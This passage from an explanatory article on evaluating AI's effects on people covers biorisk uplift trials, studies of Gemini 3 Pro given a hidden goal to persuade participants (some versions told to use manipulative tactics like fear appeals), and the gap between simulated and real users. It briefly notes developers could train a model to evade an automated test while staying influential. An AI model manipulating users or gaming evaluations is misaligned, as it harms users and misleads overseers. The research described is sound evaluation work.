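In a post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes a similar division of work for biological risk. Developers would run benchmarks on every model, and an independent series of in-depth trials, "perhaps twice annually", would check whether the benchmarks still predicted what people could do. If an eight-week trial began every six months, a model released just after one started would have no trial results of its own for almost eight months. Righetti accepts such a delay only when the chance of misuse is low and the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which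 it can't do once it has let people download the model. He suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear, when evidence is needed constantly.

### When the link fails

The scheme's weak point is its assumption that a behaviour affects people the same way whichever model produces it. Kirk and colleagues established their link with altered versions of one model. A newer model could get the same score for warmth but remember more about its users, speak aloud or contact them first, and any of these could change the effect. Developers could also train a model to avoid whatever the automated test detects without making the model less influential.

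The link can be weak even within one model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them, or read one-sided information cards. Afterwards they could act on their view, for instance by giving up part of their bonus payment for a cause.

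The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. They gave another version only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less persuasion, but the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the difference.

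A test that counted manipulative replies would therefore be a poor guide to a model's influence. It would still be useful to anyone who objects to manipulation even when it fails, as Akbulut and colleagues do. In their study, the model had the most influence on investments and the least on supplements, and Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A link found among American voters would need rechecking before anyone used it to judge financial advice in India.

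Negative results can also go out of date. The Active Site trial found that AI gave novices little benefit in the laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of physical skill may not have been the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which is a reason to repeat the trial but doesn't show that novices would now succeed.

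### Simulated users

A simulated user is much cheaper than a human participant and can talk to every new model within hours. Chang and colleagues tested whether simulated users could replace the people in ChatBench. They trained GPT-4o on real conversations about 237 questions, had it play the user on the other 159, and compared its accuracy on each question with real people's accuracy. The table shows the correlations.

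| What researchers used to predict people's accuracy | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| The model's own accuracy, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Training the simulator raised the correlation by 22 and 26 points for the two models. But the untrained simulator predicted people's results less well than testing the model alone, and for Llama the trained simulator was only 4 points better than that test. Chang and colleagues trained and tested the simulator on conversations with the same two models, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would predict results with a new model.

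The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical trial had no such training, and their results were unrelated to those of real participants. Describing symptoms may also be harder to imitate than asking about an exam question, because the simulator has to leave out the same details a worried person would.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent comparisons between real and simulated users. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 customer-service problems, such as changing a flight, to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulators also tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely complained when the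 agent made a mistake.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so simulators may not improve just because models do. Telling one simulator to behave more like the participants made some of its habits more realistic but made its overall behaviour match theirs less closely. The review *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes another study in which simulators imitated some demographic and dialect groups less accurately than others. An evaluator who relied on them could miss problems that affect only those groups.

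A simulator that makes every agent look better could still rank agents correctly. This study can't show whether simulators do so, because its participants used only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. This follows the two-speed scheme, with the simulator as the quick test.

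### Who runs these studies

Some developers and government institutes already do this work on a large scale. Google DeepMind used the method from Akbulut and colleagues' paper to produce the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro. AISI has a team that studies how AI influences people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants in two years, and finds that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

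These studies appear to be voluntary. A law that required proof of serious harm would also be hard to satisfy with an experiment, because researchers can't ethically inflict such harm on participants, so they measure small changes in belief and spending instead. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

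Outsiders also have trouble checking or extending what developers find. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues that AI companies almost certainly track harm to their users but don't publish the data or detailed methods. OpenAI's work with MIT is a partial exception, although other researchers can't repeat the analysis of ChatGPT conversations without the company's logs. The Center adds that most automated tests send prompts directly to a model, whereas the public uses a product with its own instructions and interface. Character.AI doesn't give researchers direct access to its models, so they can't run these tests on one of the products whose effects on people worry them most.
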